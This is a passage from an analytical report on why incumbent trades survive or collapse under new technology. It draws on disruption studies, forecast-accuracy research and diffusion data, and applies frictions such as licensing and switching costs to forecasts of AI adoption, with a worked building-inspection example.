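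Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took 77 supposed examples of disruption from two books by Clayton Christensen, one written with Michael Raynor, for *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review. They questioned at least one expert on each example and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end. e-Literate reports that 58 percent of the 79 experts were academics, while the rest had written histories of the industries, analyzed them for investors or worked in them.

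The researchers asked whether each example had four features that the theory predicts. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the counts.

| Feature | Examples that had it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 of 77 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 of 77 |
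| Incumbents floundered because of the disruption | 48 of 77 |
| All four | 7 of 77 |

Only seven examples had all four features, but that total is less damning than it looks, because the rarest feature appeared in just 17 examples, so at most 17 could have had all four. Digitopoly also advises caution about the result. For this report, it matters more that in 29 of the 77 examples, or 38 percent, the experts thought the new technology had not displaced the incumbents. Some incumbents gained from the technology, and others continued alongside it, as department stores did with catalogs.

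Christensen and Raynor chose the examples to illustrate disruption, so the survival rate among all threatened incumbents is probably higher than 38 percent. That figure is rough because it depends on the experts' judgment of what counts as floundering, and King concedes in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that the sample is neither random nor representative.

The experts also gave reasons for failure that have little to do with friction. In at least 40 percent of the examples, new conditions favored very large businesses, so only a few firms of any kind could survive. In at least 30 percent, so many newcomers entered that some were bound to find a better model than the handful of incumbents. Rules sometimes restricted what incumbents could do. American law schools, for example, risk their accreditation if they teach too many hours online, which limits how far they can compete with online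 legal training.

### Occupations and countries

The 271 occupations in the 1950 American census were not selected for having survived. Bessen followed them to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because another technology made the service obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Counting only disappearances misses severe declines, since an occupation can lose nine-tenths of its workers and still appear in the census.

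The US Bureau of Labor Statistics studied occupations that writers on automation had named as especially vulnerable, so the sample leans toward jobs expected to decline. It compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with projections to 2029, and found little sign that job losses were speeding up in general. The historical figures end before generative AI came into wide use, and the later ones are forecasts. The study also counts only jobs, and a trade can keep its workers while their pay or its profits fall.

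Even technologies that succeed are often adopted slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 15 major technologies reached each of 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred each date from the shape of the country's usage curve, which bends most in the early years, when each new version of a technology adds a lot. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The working version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), found an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39. It attributed 54 percent of the variation to differences between technologies and 18 percent to differences between countries, so national rules alone probably explain a modest part of the delay.

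Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag ranged from 117 years for mechanical spindles to two years for 4G mobile networks. It shrank by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, halving roughly every 60 years.

These samples have the opposite bias from a list of surviving incumbents, because they include only technologies that eventually spread widely. Their averages therefore can't be used to estimate how often promising technologies fail. The samples also record when a technology arrived in a country, but not when whatever it replaced disappeared.

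### How accurate forecasts have been

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked predictions that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation, and could verify 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

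About 37 percent of the technology forecasts succeeded. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16 percent may reflect the accuracy of that report more than the accuracy of experts in general.

The same tolerance would not make Deloitte's forecast for bank branches correct, because the number of branches was still growing between 2002 and 2008. It would extend the deadline for Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists to 2029 under the ten-year reading.

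Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. An earlier study from the same company, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), found the same balance for technology alone. Yet nearly all the famous forecasts about the seven trades were too early. People quote forecasters who predicted a business's end too soon, but rarely those who expected a business to last longer than it did. The buyers who paid $525,000 for a New York taxi medallion in 2016 made the second mistake, but their forecast is preserved only in sales records.

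A forecast of obsolescence also has to predict a technology's effect on a business, not just the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so always predicting that the incumbent would survive would have been no safer.

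Technical forecasts about computing may be an exception. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* examined 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 percent in any other field. Predictions of what computers will do may therefore deserve more trust than predictions of which trades they will end.

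### Video rental and photographic film

Some incumbents do collapse quickly. Blockbuster, the largest American video rental chain, had about 9,000 stores in 2004. It filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and had closed its last company-owned stores by early 2014. Netflix had first rented DVDs by mail for a monthly fee, with no late fees, and then streamed films.

Little protected the rental stores. Renting out films required no scarce license, no agent chose on the customer's behalf, and customers could go elsewhere any evening. The stores also had to pay rent and wages no matter how many people came in. King and Baatartogtokh quote an expert who said of Borders, the bookstore chain, that "they needed all of their customers." When Amazon took some of them, Borders could no longer cover its fixed costs.

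Photographic film fell even faster. Worldwide sales peaked around 2000 and dropped by more than 90 percent in ten years, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Film did have switching costs, because its users had to buy a new camera to go digital. But a digital camera let them see each picture at once and take another for free, and apparently that was enough to persuade them to buy one.

Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese rival, outlived its old business model mainly by moving into other businesses, using its knowledge of chemicals to make coatings, cosmetics and other products. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, it barely recovers its costs on cameras.

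### Is friction only a label?

Critics can object that "friction" only restates that an incumbent survived. Every trade has some rules, some agents and some customers who dislike change, so an analyst can call one of these the cause when an incumbent survives and say that the friction weakened when it falls. Anyone who already knows the outcome can fill in the last column of the first table this way. *Demystifying Disruption* similarly criticizes the theory of disruptive technologies for circular definitions.

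The objection is right about any friction that an analyst names only after the event. It is weaker when the friction has testable implications, because it is then more than a label. Some of these implications turned out to be false. Outside ownership did not end hourly billing at large English firms, and the Community Reinvestment Act had little effect on which American bank branches closed.

But each failed prediction also lets a believer in the theory blame a different friction. When commissions hardly moved after the realtors' settlement, the explanation shifted from the formal rule to tacit collusion. That may well be correct, and there is independent evidence of steering, but someone determined to keep the theory would say the same thing. A better test would use a prediction that rival explanations do not make.

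Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, devised one. In their model, the makers of an old technology pay legislators to regulate the new one. This is worthwhile only if the regulation would keep customers with the old technology. Write d for how productive the new technology is compared with the old, c for the cost of making a unit of equipment, τ for the extra cost that regulation adds, and α for a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output depends on equipment. The new technology spreads at once, whatever the lobbyists do, if

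d × (c / (c + τ))^α ≥ 1

Suppose regulation raises the cost from $100 to $144 and α is 0.5. The square root of 100/144 is 0.83, or 1/1.2, so a new technology at least 1.2 times as productive as the old one wins despite the regulation, and its rivals have no reason to lobby. Regulation can hold back a technology that is only 1.1 times as productive.

The model implies that weak courts, military rule and other conditions that make lobbying cheap should slow technologies that have a close older rival more than those that don't. In a country with no navigable rivers, for example, there were no canal owners to oppose the railroads. Poverty or poor schooling, by contrast, would probably slow both kinds alike.

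Comin and Hobijn tested this with data on 20 technologies in 23 leading industrial economies over 215 years. As the model predicted, the conditions that favor lobbying slowed technologies with a close older rival more than those without one. The researchers did not observe the lobbying itself, and technologies with such a rival might differ from the others in ways their controls missed. The results still support the theory, because the test could have contradicted it.

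Evidence against friction as an explanation would also include a case where regulators removed a barrier and nothing changed within ten years, though no one had named another barrier beforehand. Equal rates of income loss in capped and uncapped taxi cities would have counted against it too, but the rates differed. The most direct test would be to score many threatened trades on the four frictions now and compare how they fare later. If the best-protected trades shrank as fast as the unprotected ones, friction would explain little.

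Such a test should also record how much better and cheaper the new technology is at the start. Otherwise, someone who believes friction protects incumbents could explain away every collapse by saying the technology was too good for any friction to stop.

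## How forecasts of AI adoption can take these frictions into account

Forecasts of AI's effect on business range from upheaval within a few years to gradual change over decades. Much of the disagreement is about frictions. Some forecasters expect AI to face the same obstacles as cash machines and online home listings did, while others expect it to become capable enough to remove those obstacles.

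### Two views of how fast AI will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, based on how earlier technologies spread. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned whole factories around electric power. A company that gives its staff a chatbot may likewise have to reorganize its work before it gains much, and a better chatbot does not by itself speed up the reorganization.

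The best argument for expecting faster adoption is that a capable enough AI could redesign an office and write the software that connects it to a company's records, while an electric motor could not redesign a factory. If incumbents still refused to change, new firms with no old methods to defend could do most of their work with AI. AI also needs less new equipment than electricity did, because most customers already own a phone or computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

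The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects very capable AI soon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters moved their median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, brought the dates forward slightly, and the group felt somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved.

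This milestone describes what AI can do and what one AI company would choose. Such a company decides whether to use the AI, pays for it and keeps the savings, and no law requires a human to sign its code. The forecasts could therefore be right and still not show when a hospital would make the same choice.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect full automation of labor until 2116. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey to the need for businesses to deploy the machines. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so the gap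 probably owes more to the wording. Different framings of the same question also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years.

The two sides disagree most about what adoption still requires once AI works well. AI may do much of the remaining work if it is mostly labor, such as rewriting software and retraining staff. More capable AI helps much less if the main obstacle is getting consent from a legislature, an insurer or a manager who stands to lose from the change.

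### How many firms use AI

The main official measure of AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, in rotation from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of firms with employees had used AI in some part of the business, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025, according to the table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

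The bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent of firms said yes. Broadening the question raised the share to about 18 percent (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The share saying yes then dipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent before rising again. The share of firms unsure whether they use AI rose to 13.9 percent (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026), although nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

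Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things.

| Who is counted | What counts as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Late October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by employment | The same | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | The same | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | 41% |
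| US workers | Generative AI used for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms in an Atlanta Fed survey, weighted by employment | An executive reports some use | Late 2025 | 78% |
| US customers of the payments company Ramp | Paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 56% |

The employment-weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The workers' figure comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains why the Atlanta Fed's figure is so high. If one executive at a bank reports some use of AI, all 40,000 of the bank's employees count toward the total. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that the Ramp figure covers only businesses in Ramp's own records, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as the share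 of all businesses.

The Census figures also allow a rough estimate of the logistic curve's speed, b. Suppose that every firm will eventually use AI, so the ceiling K is 100 percent. The ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.209 to 0.326 between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, or 0.88 years, so

b = ln(0.326 / 0.209) / 0.88 ≈ 0.50

At that speed, 35 percent of firms would use AI in October 2027 and 80 percent in October 2031. If the ceiling is only 50 percent, the same two readings give a speed of 0.69, and adoption would reach 33 percent in 2027 and 48 percent in 2031. Surveys in 2027 will barely separate the two cases, which differ by 2 points that year and 32 points in 2031.

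Firms' own plans are a better guide to the next six months. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within half a year, and by the end of June the actual share matched, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Around the end of 2025, firms' survey answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI six months later, and the Census readings for May to July 2026 were between 20.6 and 21.8 percent. Managers seem to know what they are about to buy, but they may not know what their industry will look like in ten years.

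### Pay, hours and jobs

AI has had little visible effect on average pay or total employment so far. The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accounting, journalism, law and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

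Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots' effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, even for people who used one every day. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. But the work itself changed. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used one and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 85 percent spent the saved time on other tasks. Adopters were also more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other workers, but they were too few to move the average.

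Jobs for young workers in the exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the United States. The decline was no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which suggests that something else caused it. But the records end in December 2024, before companies began giving AI agents long tasks to finish alone, so they cannot show how those agents affect employment.

Employer surveys are consistent with the Danish records. When the Census Bureau last asked, between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment in the past six months and 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.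 The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 percent.

### A procedure for forecasting

The earlier cases suggest a procedure for anyone forecasting what AI will do to a trade.

1. Name the incumbent, the outcome, the date and the measure.
2. Forecast capability, adoption and displacement separately.
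3. Split the trade into segments whose customers or rules differ.
4. For each segment, ask who decides whether to use AI, who pays for it and who loses by it.
5. Name the main friction and the event that would remove it.
6. Compare the result with base rates.

Forecasts of whether AI will displace a trade's incumbents can estimate capability, adoption and lost revenue separately. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that AI will be able to do a trade's routine work by 2031. If it can, the forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that most buyers will adopt it by then, and if they do, a 40 percent chance that incumbents will lose most of their revenue. The chance of displacement by 2031 is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 19 percent. Someone who assumed that capability alone would lead to displacement would have said 80 percent.

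Splitting a forecast into too many steps makes it too low. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes six stages that a company's AI project must pass, from choosing a model to earning money from it. If each stage independently stopped 40 percent of projects, 4.7 percent (0.6^6) would get through, which resembles a widely quoted estimate that 95 percent of corporate trials of generative AI bring no measurable profit. Costa, who works for a technology services firm, offers the model as an illustration and did not measure the rates. The stages are also not independent, because a company that manages the second stage well probably manages the third well too. If the same 60 percent of companies passed every stage, 60 percent of projects would succeed. Each probability in a forecast should therefore be conditional on success at the earlier steps, and three steps are usually enough.

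The fourth step, asking who decides, needs two answers because buying a tool and using it are separate decisions. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Professionals weighed their own liability and workload as well as the tool's quality, and might ignore a tool their employer had already paid for. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the Pakistani cutters and Senegalese drivers had similar reasons. Asking who gains also helps, because people with no share in the savings have little reason to cooperate. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers' plans for AI, found that firms expected financial gains from automation but did not plan to raise wages by a comparable amount.

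Call centers have few of these frictions. The company that runs the phone line decides whether to adopt AI, pays for it and keeps the savings. The workers it would displace can rarely veto the change, and in most places no license protects them. Once chatbots can handle difficult calls, a forecaster should therefore expect AI to displace this work sooner than work that a licensed professional must sign.

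For the last step, the wider samples give rough starting points. Experts thought that new technology had failed to displace incumbents in nearly four in ten of Christensen's examples, and about 37 percent of the technology forecasts that Mullins checked came true near the predicted date. A forecaster who puts the chance of displacement within ten years at 95 percent should be able to explain why this trade differs from the cases in those samples.

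### A worked example

Imagine a trade that inspects buildings for a fee, and suppose AI can examine photographs and write the reports. All the numbers below are assumptions. Homeowners supply 30 percent of the trade's revenue and can switch whenever they like. Companies supply 40 percent under long contracts. The remaining 30 percent comes from inspections that a licensed inspector must sign by law. The share of the trade's revenue that AI has displaced after t years is

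D(t) = Σ w × K / (1 + exp(-b(t - m)))

where Σ means adding up the three segments. For each one, w is its share of revenue, K its ceiling and m its midpoint. The speed b is 0.6 throughout, so displacement takes almost seven years to climb from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling. For companies after ten years, the curve gives 50 / (1 + exp(-1.2)) = 38 percent.

| Segment | Share of revenue | Ceiling | Midpoint | Displaced after 5 years | Displaced after 10 years |
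|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 30% | 80% | Year 4 | 52% | 78% |
| Companies under contract | 40% | 50% | Year 8 | 7% | 38% |
| Inspections that need a licensed signature | 30% | 10% | Year 12 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Whole trade | 100% | | | 18% | 39% |

In year 5, a journalist who talked to homeowners would report that the trade was collapsing, while one who talked to licensed inspectors would report no change.

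If a new law makes AI reports valid without a signature, the third segment's ceiling rises from 10 to 60 percent and its midpoint moves to year 8. The next table compares this case with one where the law passes three years later and one where the signature requirement stays but AI improves faster than expected.

| Scenario | Displaced after 5 years | Displaced after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Law unchanged | 18.4% | 39.4% |
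| Signature rule ends today | 20.9% | 52.6% |
| Signature rule ends in three years (midpoint year 11) | 18.8% | 45.1% |
| Law unchanged, but every midpoint comes two years earlier | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Ending the signature rule adds only 2.5 points after five years but 13 after ten, so an analyst who checked after five years might wrongly conclude that the rule didn't matter. Faster AI adds 9 points after five years but only 4 after ten, because by year ten the segments that adopt early are close to their ceilings. A five-year forecast therefore depends mostly on the midpoints, and a ten-year forecast more on the ceilings, which in this trade depend partly on the law.

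If the forecaster thinks the chance of immediate repeal is 40 percent, the weighted average forecast for year 10 is 0.4 × 52.6 + 0.6 × 39.4 = 44.7 percent. Neither scenario produces that figure, so it is more useful to publish both scenarios' forecasts and the odds of each.

Displacement alone also does not determine how much work the inspectors will have. If the law stays the same, the whole market must grow by 1 / (1 - 0.394) - 1, or 65 percent, for them to have as much work in year 10 as they have today. If the rule ends today, the market must grow by 111 percent.

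### Which frictions AI weakens

Switching costs are probably falling fastest, at least for software. Companies have long kept old systems because replacing them took years and could go badly wrong. AI agents that write code make it easier to build a replacement. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves.

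Rewriting a program is easier than replacing a hospital's record system because the engineer can check whether the new version behaves like the old one, and users may not notice the change. A hospital also has to clean up its data, decide who may see what, satisfy its auditors and retrain its staff. The obstacles to corporate AI that Costa lists are mostly tasks like these. AI can help with some of them, but a manager still has to accept responsibility for the result.

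Customers' inertia may also weaken. Many depositors accept poor interest rates because moving money is a chore. An AI agent that watched rates and moved savings automatically would take away much of the income that keeps quiet bank branches open. This is still speculation. The agent would need the customer's trust and the banks' permission to move money, and banks that profit from inertia have little reason to make that easy.

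Principal-agent problems could shrink if buyers used AI to check what they buy. A client could ask it whether a legal brief should have taken forty hours, and a factory owner could ask how many pentagons fit on a sheet. Unlike the lawyer or the factory's workers, the AI would not lose pay if the answer was inconvenient. But experts can also use AI to produce more for the buyer to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied developers at a company with a mandate to double output. After adopting AI, developers submitted about 36 percent more code changes each per month, or 15 percent more after controlling for factors that affected everyone in the same month. Their colleagues still had to review these changes. AI therefore makes checking easier only if it speeds up checking more than it speeds up the work.

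Statutes and liability do not weaken just because AI improves. In Comin and Hobijn's model of lobbying, a technology that is good enough spreads even if regulation makes it more expensive. But a rule that a physician must sign each reading, or that a human must drive each taxi, works more like a ban than a cost, so no improvement can overcome it alone. Better AI can still help adoption indirectly by making the rule more expensive to keep and by producing safety records that persuade legislators.

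AI can also create new frictions. Ride-hailing drivers had no reason to lobby against driverless cars until the cars worked, and insurers had no reason to write AI exclusions until hospitals wanted to rely on software. Opposition tends to grow as the threat becomes credible, so displacement may slow just as the technology improves.

### Using past inertia to dismiss a fast change

Predictions of rapid change are sometimes right, even though the billable hour and real estate commissions have lasted. Photographic film lost more than 90 percent of its sales in ten years, and customers left video rental stores almost as fast. Both businesses had looked safe until shortly before they collapsed. The S-shaped adoption curve is nearly flat at first, so several years of slow growth are normal even for a technology that later takes over.

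A few years with little change are weak evidence that AI will not displace a trade. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AI will displace a trade within ten years, and little happens in the first two. The chance of seeing this is perhaps 95 percent if displacement is not coming and 80 percent if it is. The probability that displacement is not coming therefore rises only from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 percent.

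Even careful studies that find AI has had no effect on employment may be consistent with a large one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked whether American employment data could detect the job losses if employers had turned every hour saved by AI into job cuts. Workers used generative AI for only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent. On the dates that match one of the studies, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours, so full conversion would mean an employment response of 0.36 per unit of AI time. The data could not rule out responses below 0.39, so they are consistent with both no displacement and full conversion.

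By Meng and Chen's calculation, even full conversion would have cut total employment by only about 2 percent when AI use was this light, so a forecaster should not treat "no detectable effect" as "no effect." The same conversion rate would matter far more if people used AI for half their working hours. Meng and Chen did not show that employers made such cuts, and their calculation assumes that occupations respond to AI in the same way.

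History is also a weaker guide if AI gets better at the work of adoption itself. No earlier technology could write the software for its own installation or advise a manager on reorganizing a department. If AI does this well, adoption curves like hybrid corn's will underestimate how fast it spreads, at least in segments where the obstacle is the labor of adopting it. Segments where the obstacle is getting people's consent would change more slowly, so the strongest signs of faster adoption than in the past should appear where few people have to agree, such as in software companies.

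Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. For a single trade, the equivalents might be an insurer that covers work no human has checked, a legislature that drops a signature rule, or an entrant without licensed staff that keeps its customers when contracts come up for renewal. After any one of these, forecasters should immediately bring forward the affected segment's midpoint, even if adoption in the trade has been slow for ten years.
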